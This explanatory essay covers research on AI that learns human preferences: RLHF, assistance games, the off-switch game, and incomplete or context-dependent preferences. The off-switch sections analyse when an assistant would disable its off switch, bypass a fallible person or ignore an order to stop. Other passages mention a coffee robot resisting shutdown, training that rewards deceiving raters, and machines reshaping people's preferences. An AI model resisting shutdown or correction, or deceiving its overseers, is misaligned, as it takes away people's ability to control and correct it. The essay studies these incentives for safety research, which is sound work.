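# Open research questions in building AI that serves human preferences

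## What does it mean for a machine to serve human preferences?

One proposal for making artificial intelligence safe is to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which they learn from what people do. Its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who set it out in *Human Compatible* (2019). The proposal draws on economics and philosophy as much as on machine learning, because economists and philosophers developed the theory of what a preference is and when a number can represent it. The disputes they have not settled are therefore also problems for the proposal.

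### The fixed objective

In most AI research, a designer writes down an objective and the machine finds the behaviour that scores best on it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model. A route planner, for example, is given a destination and the travel time for each stretch of road, and searches for the fastest route. A reinforcement learning system receives numerical rewards and learns, by trial and error, the behaviour that collects the most of them. Other disciplines work the same way. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise expected loss and economists maximise welfare.

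Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch a cup of coffee, scoring 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. If it waits in the queue, it has a 95% chance of getting the coffee before the café closes; if it pushes to the front, the chance is 97%. The robot pushes to the front because its objective does not include the other customers' interests. It will also pay any price for the coffee. If somebody reaches for its off switch, it scores better by blocking the hand because, as Russell (2019) writes in *Provably Beneficial AI*, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot therefore resists being switched off even though nobody programmed it to want to survive.

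The designer can add terms for manners, money and the off switch, but something else will still be missing. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that designers cannot include every goal, exception and caveat with its correct weight, and do not even know what the right ones are.

Fixed objectives still suit some settings, such as a game of Go, where winning is all that matters. Russell therefore treats the standard model as a special case, sound only where people can state everything relevant that the machine can affect. The more a machine can affect, the less often people can do this.

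### Russell's three principles

*Human Compatible* offers three principles in place of the standard model. Russell wrote them for the people who design machines, not as rules to code into the machines.

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

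Under the first principle, the machine has no interests of its own, not even self-preservation. For the second, Russell wants the machine to give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. Otherwise the machine could never learn that people hold a preference it had ruled out at the start, because a learner that follows Bayes' rule multiplies its starting probability for each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Russell defines behaviour very broadly, to include choices, commands, requests and permissions, but also inaction, and even the objects and institutions that people have made. The formal version of the proposal is the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows.

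Russell uses "preferences" to mean "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The definition includes lotteries because no action guarantees its result, so a machine is always choosing between them. It covers complete futures so that nothing is left out, as the queue was left out of the coffee robot's objective. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a forum summary of the book, compares this to choosing between films that each show a whole life from start to finish. It objects that nobody could take in all the lives open to a person. Even an enormous computer would have to simplify them, and it is unclear where to start.

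The objection is fair. The definition describes an ideal ranking of whole futures that no one has consulted or could write down. A machine would have to estimate that ranking from people's actual choices, which are between smaller things such as jobs, sandwiches and holidays. Some critics go further and deny that preferences are the right target.

### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* roughly defines preferring one option to another as finding it more desirable or more worth choosing. A preference therefore compares options without assigning them numbers. Machines that calculate need numbers, and the usual justification for assigning them is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem assumes that a person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, called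 axioms.

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, there is some probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability *p* and A otherwise.
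- **Independence.** If the person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same chance of some third lottery does not change the preference.

The theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function *u*, a number for each outcome, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

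EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The theorem applies even if the person has no such numbers in mind, as long as their preferences fit together as if they did. The scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves every preference unchanged.

The encyclopedia illustrates the construction with three holiday destinations. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

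An assistant with these three numbers can judge gambles that the person has never considered. Suppose it must book one of two uncertain packages. The first gives a 50% chance of Bangkok and otherwise Amsterdam, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The second gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, for 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so the assistant should book the second. The ranking of the cities alone would not be enough to decide this, because if the person's point of indifference were 0.9 instead of 0.75, the ranking would be the same but the Bangkok package would be better, at 0.45.

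Reinforcement learning uses a related but different quantity. A reward function gives a number for each step of behaviour, and the system learns to maximise the sum over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1

Adding up the rewards over a complete future gives that future a utility, so every reward function defines a utility function over complete futures. But not every such utility function can be written as a sum of rewards. For example, someone may care that a promise made on Monday is kept on Friday. Scoring each day separately cannot express this preference unless Friday's description includes a record of Monday. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that theorists have shown how to adapt the usual reinforcement learning framework to the von Neumann-Morgenstern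 theorem, but that practitioners rarely use the adaptation.

### Learning the numbers from people

If designers cannot write the reward function, perhaps a machine can infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and learns how to behave. Russell wrote about the inverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. For example, suppose a commuter takes a £2 bus each morning when a £14 taxi would save 15 minutes. If the two rides are otherwise alike, the commuter values those 15 minutes at less than £12. If the commuter switches to the taxi when it rains, the observer learns something about the value of staying dry. Each choice rules out some reward functions but leaves many possible, and all the inferences assume that the commuter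 chooses well.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that made learning from preferences common practice, above all through the chatbot ChatGPT. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements on which of two answers to the same question is better, and fit a reward model to them, a second network that gives each answer a score. The usual formula makes the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 equal to

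e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, a lead of two points to about 88%. In the last step developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central move as replacing numerical rewards, which people find hard to give, with comparisons.

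RLHF comes closest to Russell's principles in its source of information, which is human behaviour. Raters' comparisons are a thin slice of that behaviour, since choosing between two texts reveals far less than a lifetime of choices would. Human data is also optional, and Lambert reports that many teams new to the method use judgements from another AI model instead. RLHF is also now only one stage of training. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where designers fix the objective in advance, as in the standard model.

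It is more doubtful whether RLHF makes human preferences the machine's only objective. Training maximises the reward model's score, which Lambert calls at best a proxy, and a system that optimises heavily for a proxy can raise the score without improving its answers. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters can also mistake an unhelpful action for a helpful one, so that training rewards deception. By Russell's standard, an answer that merely fools the rater has no value, because the preference is for good help and not for the feeling of having received it.

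RLHF as practised handles uncertainty about preferences poorly. Standard training finds the single setting of the reward model that best fits the comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) observes that this provides no measure of uncertainty about the preferences learned. Laidlaw and colleagues see the effect in conversation, where a model trained to produce highly rated single answers has little reason to hedge or to ask what the user meant. If raters gave high marks to clarifying questions, the model would ask more of them, but it would have learned a style that raters like rather than learned to ask because the answer would change what it does next.

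One Bayesian method estimates the uncertainty in the reward model's final layer, which has about 512 parameters, to decide which comparisons to request from people. This improves data collection but does not by itself make the finished assistant uncertain about what the person it is serving wants. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the use of reward uncertainty among the significant challenges for RLHF. How much this uncertainty matters depends on how the assistant is used. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis in which building one objective into a model helps as long as that objective is stable and matches what users need. When needs vary, the model is less flexible than an idealised design that learns the objective first and then picks its answer.

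### What Russell left open

Russell did not present his proposal as finished. In *If We Succeed* he calls for rebuilding the field's main techniques, including search, planning and reinforcement learning, because each assumes a known objective. He then discusses difficulties that come from people.

The most immediate difficulty is that people act irrationally, in the sense that their actions do not reflect their preferences. Someone who loses a chess game has made a mistake somewhere, but a machine that assumed the loser was perfectly rational might conclude that the loser wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, the machine needs an account of how human minds work, including their limits, and nobody has a complete one.

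Behaviour is also organised in layers. Someone writing an essay does not weigh every possible sequence of words. They commit to the essay, then to an introduction, then to a sentence, and finally to individual keystrokes. A machine that observes only the keystrokes will find it hard to infer the reasons for them, because those reasons lie in several overlapping commitments.

A machine's actions also affect many people, whose preferences conflict. Russell mentions people with evil preferences, goods that people value only because others have less of them, and the problem of comparing one person's preferences with another's. The holiday example shows one reason this comparison is hard. Two people can have identical utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, the trips range from torment to a dream come true for one of them and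 only from bad to quite bad for the other. Their choices alone don't give a machine a common unit for weighing one person's gain against the other's loss.

Preferences also change with experience, which Russell calls their plasticity. Newborn infants, for example, have nothing like the preferences of adults. This raises the question of whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has today, the ones they will have years from now, or some average of the two. Worse, it might be easier for a machine to change what people want than to give them what they want, and it might change their preferences in steps too small for anyone to notice.

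Russell also worries that, even if researchers resolved his other concerns, people might hand over the running of their civilisation to machines and gradually lose the ability to run it themselves, as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Machines that served human preferences well might recognise this danger and hold back so that people had to do things for themselves. But this takes effort, and short-sighted people may choose to build machines that help a little more than they should.

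## What does a machine gain from being uncertain about what people want?

Russell's second principle is that the machine starts out uncertain about human preferences. The argument for it is that an uncertain machine has a reason to watch people, ask them questions and let them stop it. Researchers test this argument in assistance games, where they can calculate the best behaviour for both the person and the machine.

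### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for two players, a person and an assistant. It has these parts:

- a set of states, *S*, that the world can be in
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- a transition rule, T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which gives the probability of each next state after the person does a_H and the assistant does a_R in state s
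- a set, Θ, of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this person wants
- a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share
- a prior, P₀(s₀, θ), which gives the starting probability of each first state and each θ
- a discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players act and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that together give the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The game has only one person, so a version for several people would first need a way to combine their rewards.

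The game differs from inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the assistant's objective is always the person's reward. An assistant that watches someone get coffee every morning learns to bring them coffee, whereas a machine that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the person knows that the assistant is learning and can choose to teach it. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching.

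In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person teaches an assistant their preferences by making two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at the start the assistant considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But an assistant that saw two staples would infer a strong preference for them and make 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If the person makes one of each, the assistant makes 50 of each and the total is 51, about 4 more, even though the person's own two items are worth 0.02 less.

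In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. An assistant that assumes it is watching a lone expert will therefore misread a person who is trying to teach it.

The same researchers tested teaching in a simulation in which a program playing the person steered a robot around a grid. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that simply collected the most reward. Because a program played the person, the experiment did not test whether people teach this way.

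### The off-switch game

The best-known use of the framework is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a single decision. An assistant could take some action but does not know how much the action is worth to the person. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

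Suppose an assistant is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the assistant instead defers to a person who knows the action's value and never errs, the person allows the action only when it is good, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The assistant therefore scores better by leaving its off switch alone, even without a rule telling it to.

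Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be good or bad. They compare the result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the free information is the person's choice of whether to switch the assistant off, which shows whether the action is good.

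The result depends on the assistant keeping its uncertainty instead of replacing the possible reward functions with their average. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can make that replacement without changing the system's behaviour, because the system cannot learn more about its reward. Here, averaging would make the gamble an action worth exactly 2, and the assistant would count every press of the switch as a loss of 2.

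The benefit of waiting also depends on the person basing their decision on what the action is worth. If the switch went off at random with probability *q*, waiting would yield 2(1 − q), which is less than acting would.

### When deference fails

People do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, they allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring then yields

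0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At *e* = 0.4, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above 0.4 the assistant does better by bypassing the person. If the assistant gives the action a probability *p* of being good, acting yields 20*p* − 10 and deferring yields 10(*p* − *e*). Deferring is therefore better when *e*, the person's chance of error, is less than 1 − *p*, the chance the assistant gives to the action being bad. The table gives the expected values.

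| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Sometimes a machine is right to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

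They also analyse a more realistic kind of error, Boltzmann rationality, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the assistant's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises as the action gets better, so it measures how well the person's decisions track the action's value. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains from the person's judgement. The second is what it would lose if the overruling were unrelated to the action's value. As the assistant learns more, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term.

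This is the basis of an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. An assistant that defers only because it has something to learn will stop deferring once it has learned enough, and a better learner will stop sooner. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the premise by proving, for several models of human error, that an assistant facing a fallible person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The bottom row of the table shows that a little uncertainty is not enough.

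Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the assistant can learn about the objective only from the person's decision about the switch. An assistant with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources to find out what the person wants, and then decide for itself whether to act.

One reply is that an assistant that really knows what the person wants does not need correction, since it would override only mistaken interruptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not claim this. They point out that the person may know something about the world that the assistant does not, so even an assistant with perfect knowledge of the person's preferences could choose a disastrous action. An assistant that allowed for this would still be uncertain about the value of its actions, and so have a reason to defer.

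A harder problem for this reply is that an assistant can be confident and wrong. Suppose its designers left out something the person cares about, so it gives a harmful action a 99% chance of being good. The person, who errs 10% of the time, orders it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the order lowers the probability only to about 92%. The action still has an expected value of about 8.3, so the assistant carries on. If it had started at 60%, the same order would have lowered the probability to about 14%, and it would have stopped. The off switch matters most when the assistant's model is wrong, but the same error can leave the assistant with no reason to obey an order to stop.

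In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes a machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey concludes that shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions. For example, it might depend on one small module that programmers have verified, rather than on a correct prior over everything people might want. Carey also describes difficulties with simple ways of building such a guarantee into a system that learns values.

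### How obedient should an assistant be?

Making an overconfident assistant more uncertain can make it easier to correct, but more uncertainty than the evidence warrants can limit how much it helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this effect for an assistant that receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

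*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studies a robot that estimates a person's reward function from that person's orders. The reward depends on a list of features, such as speed or comfort, each with a weight. If the robot's list leaves out a feature that matters to the person, the robot obeys less than it should. If the list includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more, but it still produces more value than a robot that obeys every order. Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

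The paper also describes a way for the robot to detect a missing feature. A robot that always adopts the weights that make the orders so far most probable should nearly always obey the first order, because some set of weights will almost always make a single order sensible. If its calculations favour disobeying that order, its list of features is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. The robot can run this test without knowing what is missing, which partly answers Carey's worry, but the test only catches errors that affect its response to early orders.

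In the long run, the paper favours robots that decide for themselves when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly. Most of the critics would accept this, but they doubt that anyone could tell from outside whether a robot's model was good enough.

### Can anyone solve these games?

An ideal player's behaviour is hard to find because the assistant must plan over everything it might come to believe about θ. The original paper showed that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see everything that matters. The assistant then needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the history of the game. But the number of actions in the reduced problem grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized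 Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Its method also works without assuming that the person is rational.

Even so, experiments usually had about ten possible goals or fewer until Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In this simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan. Both players gain a point each time either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake.

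PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. An assistant that does not know the plan makes many mistakes at first, and the score also depends on what the person does. The clearest pattern in the early data was therefore that touching blocks loses points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change abandons the shared reward and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

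Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. In tests with a simulated person and unfamiliar houses, the assistant built 27% of the house, while the best PPO version built about 7%. The simulated person had to place or break 158 blocks, down from 200.

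These results depend on the simulated person used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of this person. The models that simply pursued the reward predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined planning with imitation, based on recordings of five people over 18 sessions.

They then tested the assistant on 16 people. Each participant practised building a house, then built it four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections: when someone broke one or two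 misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them.

The study shows that a learned assistant can act usefully even when it is extremely uncertain about a goal. It does not compare assistance games with full RLHF, because the imitating assistant corresponds only to the first stage of RLHF. It also avoids the hardest part of Russell's proposal, since the designers knew the exact form of the reward and knew that a house plan contained everything relevant. The assistant therefore could not have the kind of wrong model that worries Carey.

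Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. A simulated user would have a written task that the assistant can't see, and a second model would judge whether the conversation completed it. The assistant would gain from asking questions but not from fooling the user, as long as the second model judges accurately.

### What the 2026 algorithms guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a simpler game played over many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and then both see the reward. At first they have no shared understanding of what the person's actions mean, so they must develop one while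 also trying to earn a high reward.

The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of that benchmark. Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% level grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players agree on a code beforehand. With each round's reward between 0 and 1, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 per round without a code and 0.01 with one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

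The 63% comes from diminishing returns. If the person has *k* possible actions and they serve only as signals, the assistant can give at most *k* different responses, each of which satisfies some set of preferences. Choosing the best *k* responses is the same as maximum coverage, a computer science problem of picking *k* sets that together cover as many items as possible. Each new set tends to add less than the one before. Guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the same limit applies to assistance games, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This is a worst-case limit, and a particular game may go much better.

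The guarantee also requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, so preferences may change from round to round but not in response to what the players do. Without this condition, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the players can fall short by a constant amount per round, however long they play. In their example, there are *N* possible preferences and the person has only *N* − 1 signals. An adversary who sees the history can always pick a next preference that the players will get right at most half the time, while the best fixed pair would have been right at least (*N* − 1)/*N* of the time. With five preferences, the best fixed pair would be right at least 80% of the time. The weaker guarantee requires 63% of that, which is just over half, so it fails too.

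The guarantee does not cover preferences that respond to the assistant. People's preferences do respond to what happens to them, although people do not choose their wants to defeat an assistant.

### One action, correctly understood

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) examines when a single human action is enough for the assistant to learn what the person wants. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while Shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

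Suppose the robot begins with a 20% probability that the person wants A, and the person places a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone who wanted A would always do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time. The probability of A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had placed a block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also makes B. Someone who wants A therefore has no way to get it whenever the starting probability of A is below one third.

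Lazarski and Fisac's proposed robot assumes that the person has considered how a simpler robot would respond. Someone who wanted B would place a block on top, because even the simpler robot would then certainly finish the shape correctly. The robot can therefore conclude from a single block placed at the side that the person wants A. This calculation is no harder than planning with a known goal.

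The proof covers games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. It also assumes the players are almost perfectly rational. When the robot starts out strongly expecting B, the person may gain so little from signalling carefully that only an extremely precise reasoner would do it.

Earlier critics objected that such robots depend too heavily on people choosing their actions as signals. Lazarski and Fisac reply that, whether or not people signal this way, the robot responds more to what they do and so gives them more control over the result. In the example, suppose 20% of people want A and 80% want B. If everyone signals as the theory assumes, the new robot builds the right shape every time and the ordinary one 80% of the time. If people simply place any block that fits their shape, half of those who want B will start at the side, and the new robot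 will misread all of them. Its success rate then falls to 60%, while the ordinary robot's stays at 80%. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in calculations, without human participants, so they leave open which kind of behavior is closer to that of real people.

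## Do human preferences have the structure that the mathematics assumes?

Assistance games assume that the person has a reward function, which the assistant cannot see. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem supplies a utility function only for someone who can compare any two options (completeness) and whose preferences never form a cycle (transitivity). Learning that function from people's answers also requires that the answers don't depend on how the question is asked. Reinforcement learning further requires that a sum of rewards over steps can express what the person wants. There are reasons to doubt all four assumptions, and the doubts call for different fixes.

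### Options that people cannot rank

Suppose someone has two job offers. Job A scores 8 for meaning and 3 for pay, and job B scores 3 for meaning and 8 for pay. After careful thought, the person prefers neither. If the jobs were equally good, any improvement to A, however small, would make it the better choice. A's employer then raises the pay score to 4. The person prefers this new offer to the original A but still cannot rank it against B, so A and B were not equally good.

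This is the small-improvement argument, associated with the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang. Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Chang holds that they are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a preferential gap. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It also cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people's preferences have gaps.

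A sceptic can reply that the person does have a complete ranking but cannot see it clearly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a model in which a person notices a difference in utility only when it exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the utilities of A, B and A-plus are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, a single utility function produces the same pattern, in which the person prefers A-plus to A but cannot separate either from B.

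The size of the improvement helps distinguish the two explanations. With a fixed threshold, an improvement that leaves B unranked can be at most twice the threshold. Suppose someone prefers a job with a £500 raise to the same job without it, but still can't rank that job against B after a £5,000 raise. If each pound matters about equally, poor discernment with one threshold cannot explain this. The sceptic would have to add that people judge unlike things more coarsely than like ones, which is plausible but makes the theory much harder to test.

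### Several utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can represent a ranking with gaps. The person prefers one option to another only if every function gives it a higher value. In the job example, the set could contain the functions *w* × meaning + (1 − *w*) × pay for every weight *w* from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Weight on meaning | A | A-plus | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
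| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

A-plus is better than A in every row, so the person prefers it. B is better than A-plus in the top row but worse in the others, so the person does not rank the two. No single weight could produce this pattern, because only a weight of 0.5 makes A and B equal, and at that weight A-plus is better than B.

An assistant can therefore discard A without asking. It should then show the person A-plus and B, explain the trade-off and leave the choice to them. If it has to act before they answer, it should try to keep both offers open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that treats one career as best may steer people towards it before they have formed a preference.

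The number of options the assistant should show depends on the rule it uses to discard them. Suppose a third employer offers job C, which scores 5.5 on both counts. If the assistant discards a job only when some other job beats it at every weight, it will keep C, because no job does that. But if it keeps only jobs that are the best at some weight, it will drop C, which is never the best. Benavoli and colleagues consider both rules, and the theory of incomplete preferences alone doesn't determine which one to use.

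Uncertainty about a single utility function cannot replace a set of utility functions. In the off-switch game, the assistant defers because the person knows something it doesn't. But someone torn between A-plus and B may have no answer to give. An assistant that assumes one true weight will keep asking, or treat an answer given under pressure as evidence of that weight, while one that works with a set can accept "I can't rank them" as a full answer.

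Benavoli and colleagues show that a machine can learn a set of utility functions from choices. They gave a simulated person two hidden utility functions and let the person answer "both" when the two conflicted. From 100 choices among 60 options, their method recovered two functions that gave the same choices.

### Money pumps

One argument that rational people must have complete and transitive preferences is that people without such preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each seem acceptable. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay £1 for each improvement. If they start with A, they will pay to switch to B, then to C, then back to A, and will have lost £3.

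A person who foresees all three trades can escape this version. They know that if they take C, they will then swap it for A, so when they hold B, they are choosing between keeping it and ending up with A. They prefer B, so they stop. Defenders of transitivity therefore rely on more elaborate sequences of trades.

There is a similar argument against incomplete preferences. Someone may prefer A-plus to A but have no preference between either one and B. If they hold A-plus, they may swap it for B and then swap B for A, which leaves them with something they consider worse than what they started with. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave the most extensive version of this argument in 2022. He defended completeness first and then used it to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence, so his case for all four axioms depends on that defense.

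In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that people can avoid the pump by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, someone who gave up A-plus for B must then refuse A. Sami Petersen formalized a rule of this kind and showed that it protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

The rule's drawback is that it makes choices depend on the past. Someone who started with B may swap it for A, but someone who gave up A-plus to get B may not, even though both hold the same job and face the same offer. Gustafsson accepts a principle that forbids this, namely that only the options still ahead should matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this principle is the weaker commitment. They seem right, at least about this example, since remembering what you gave up is an ordinary way to avoid a bad bargain. An assistant acting for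 such a person would also need to remember what that person gave up.

### Preferences that depend on the question

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of gambles. One gamble in each pair offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a large prize. Participants chose between the two and, separately, put a price on each. Many chose the gamble with the likelier prize but put a higher price on the other.

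For example, suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of £10 and another a 20% chance of £45, so both are worth £9 on average. Someone chooses the first bet over the second, but prices the first at £8 and the second at £10. If they will trade at those prices, a trader can sell them the second bet for £10, swap it for the first, which they prefer, and then buy the first back for £8. The person has then lost £2 and has neither bet.

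One explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they name a price and on the chance of winning when they choose. If so, there may be no ranking that both questions measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's later work to support the view that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they have to make a decision.

Someone who believes that people have stable preferences could reply that one of the two questions measures them badly. An assistant could then correct for the bias, but the two answers alone do not show which question is biased. Whether or not preferences are stable, developers who train a reward model on comparisons could get a different model if they asked the same raters for scores.

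Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. Almost everybody would choose £10 over £5 however they were asked, and the person with the job offers would always choose A-plus over A. The form of the question can matter most when an option is better in one respect and worse in another, which is also when gaps in preferences appear.

Gaps in a person's preferences and dependence on context are still different problems. Benavoli and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement of rationality that making a shortlist first should not change which options a person finally selects. People who follow either of the rules for incomplete preferences above meet this requirement, but someone whose ranking changes with the question may not even have a stable set of utility functions.

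### What a sum of rewards cannot express

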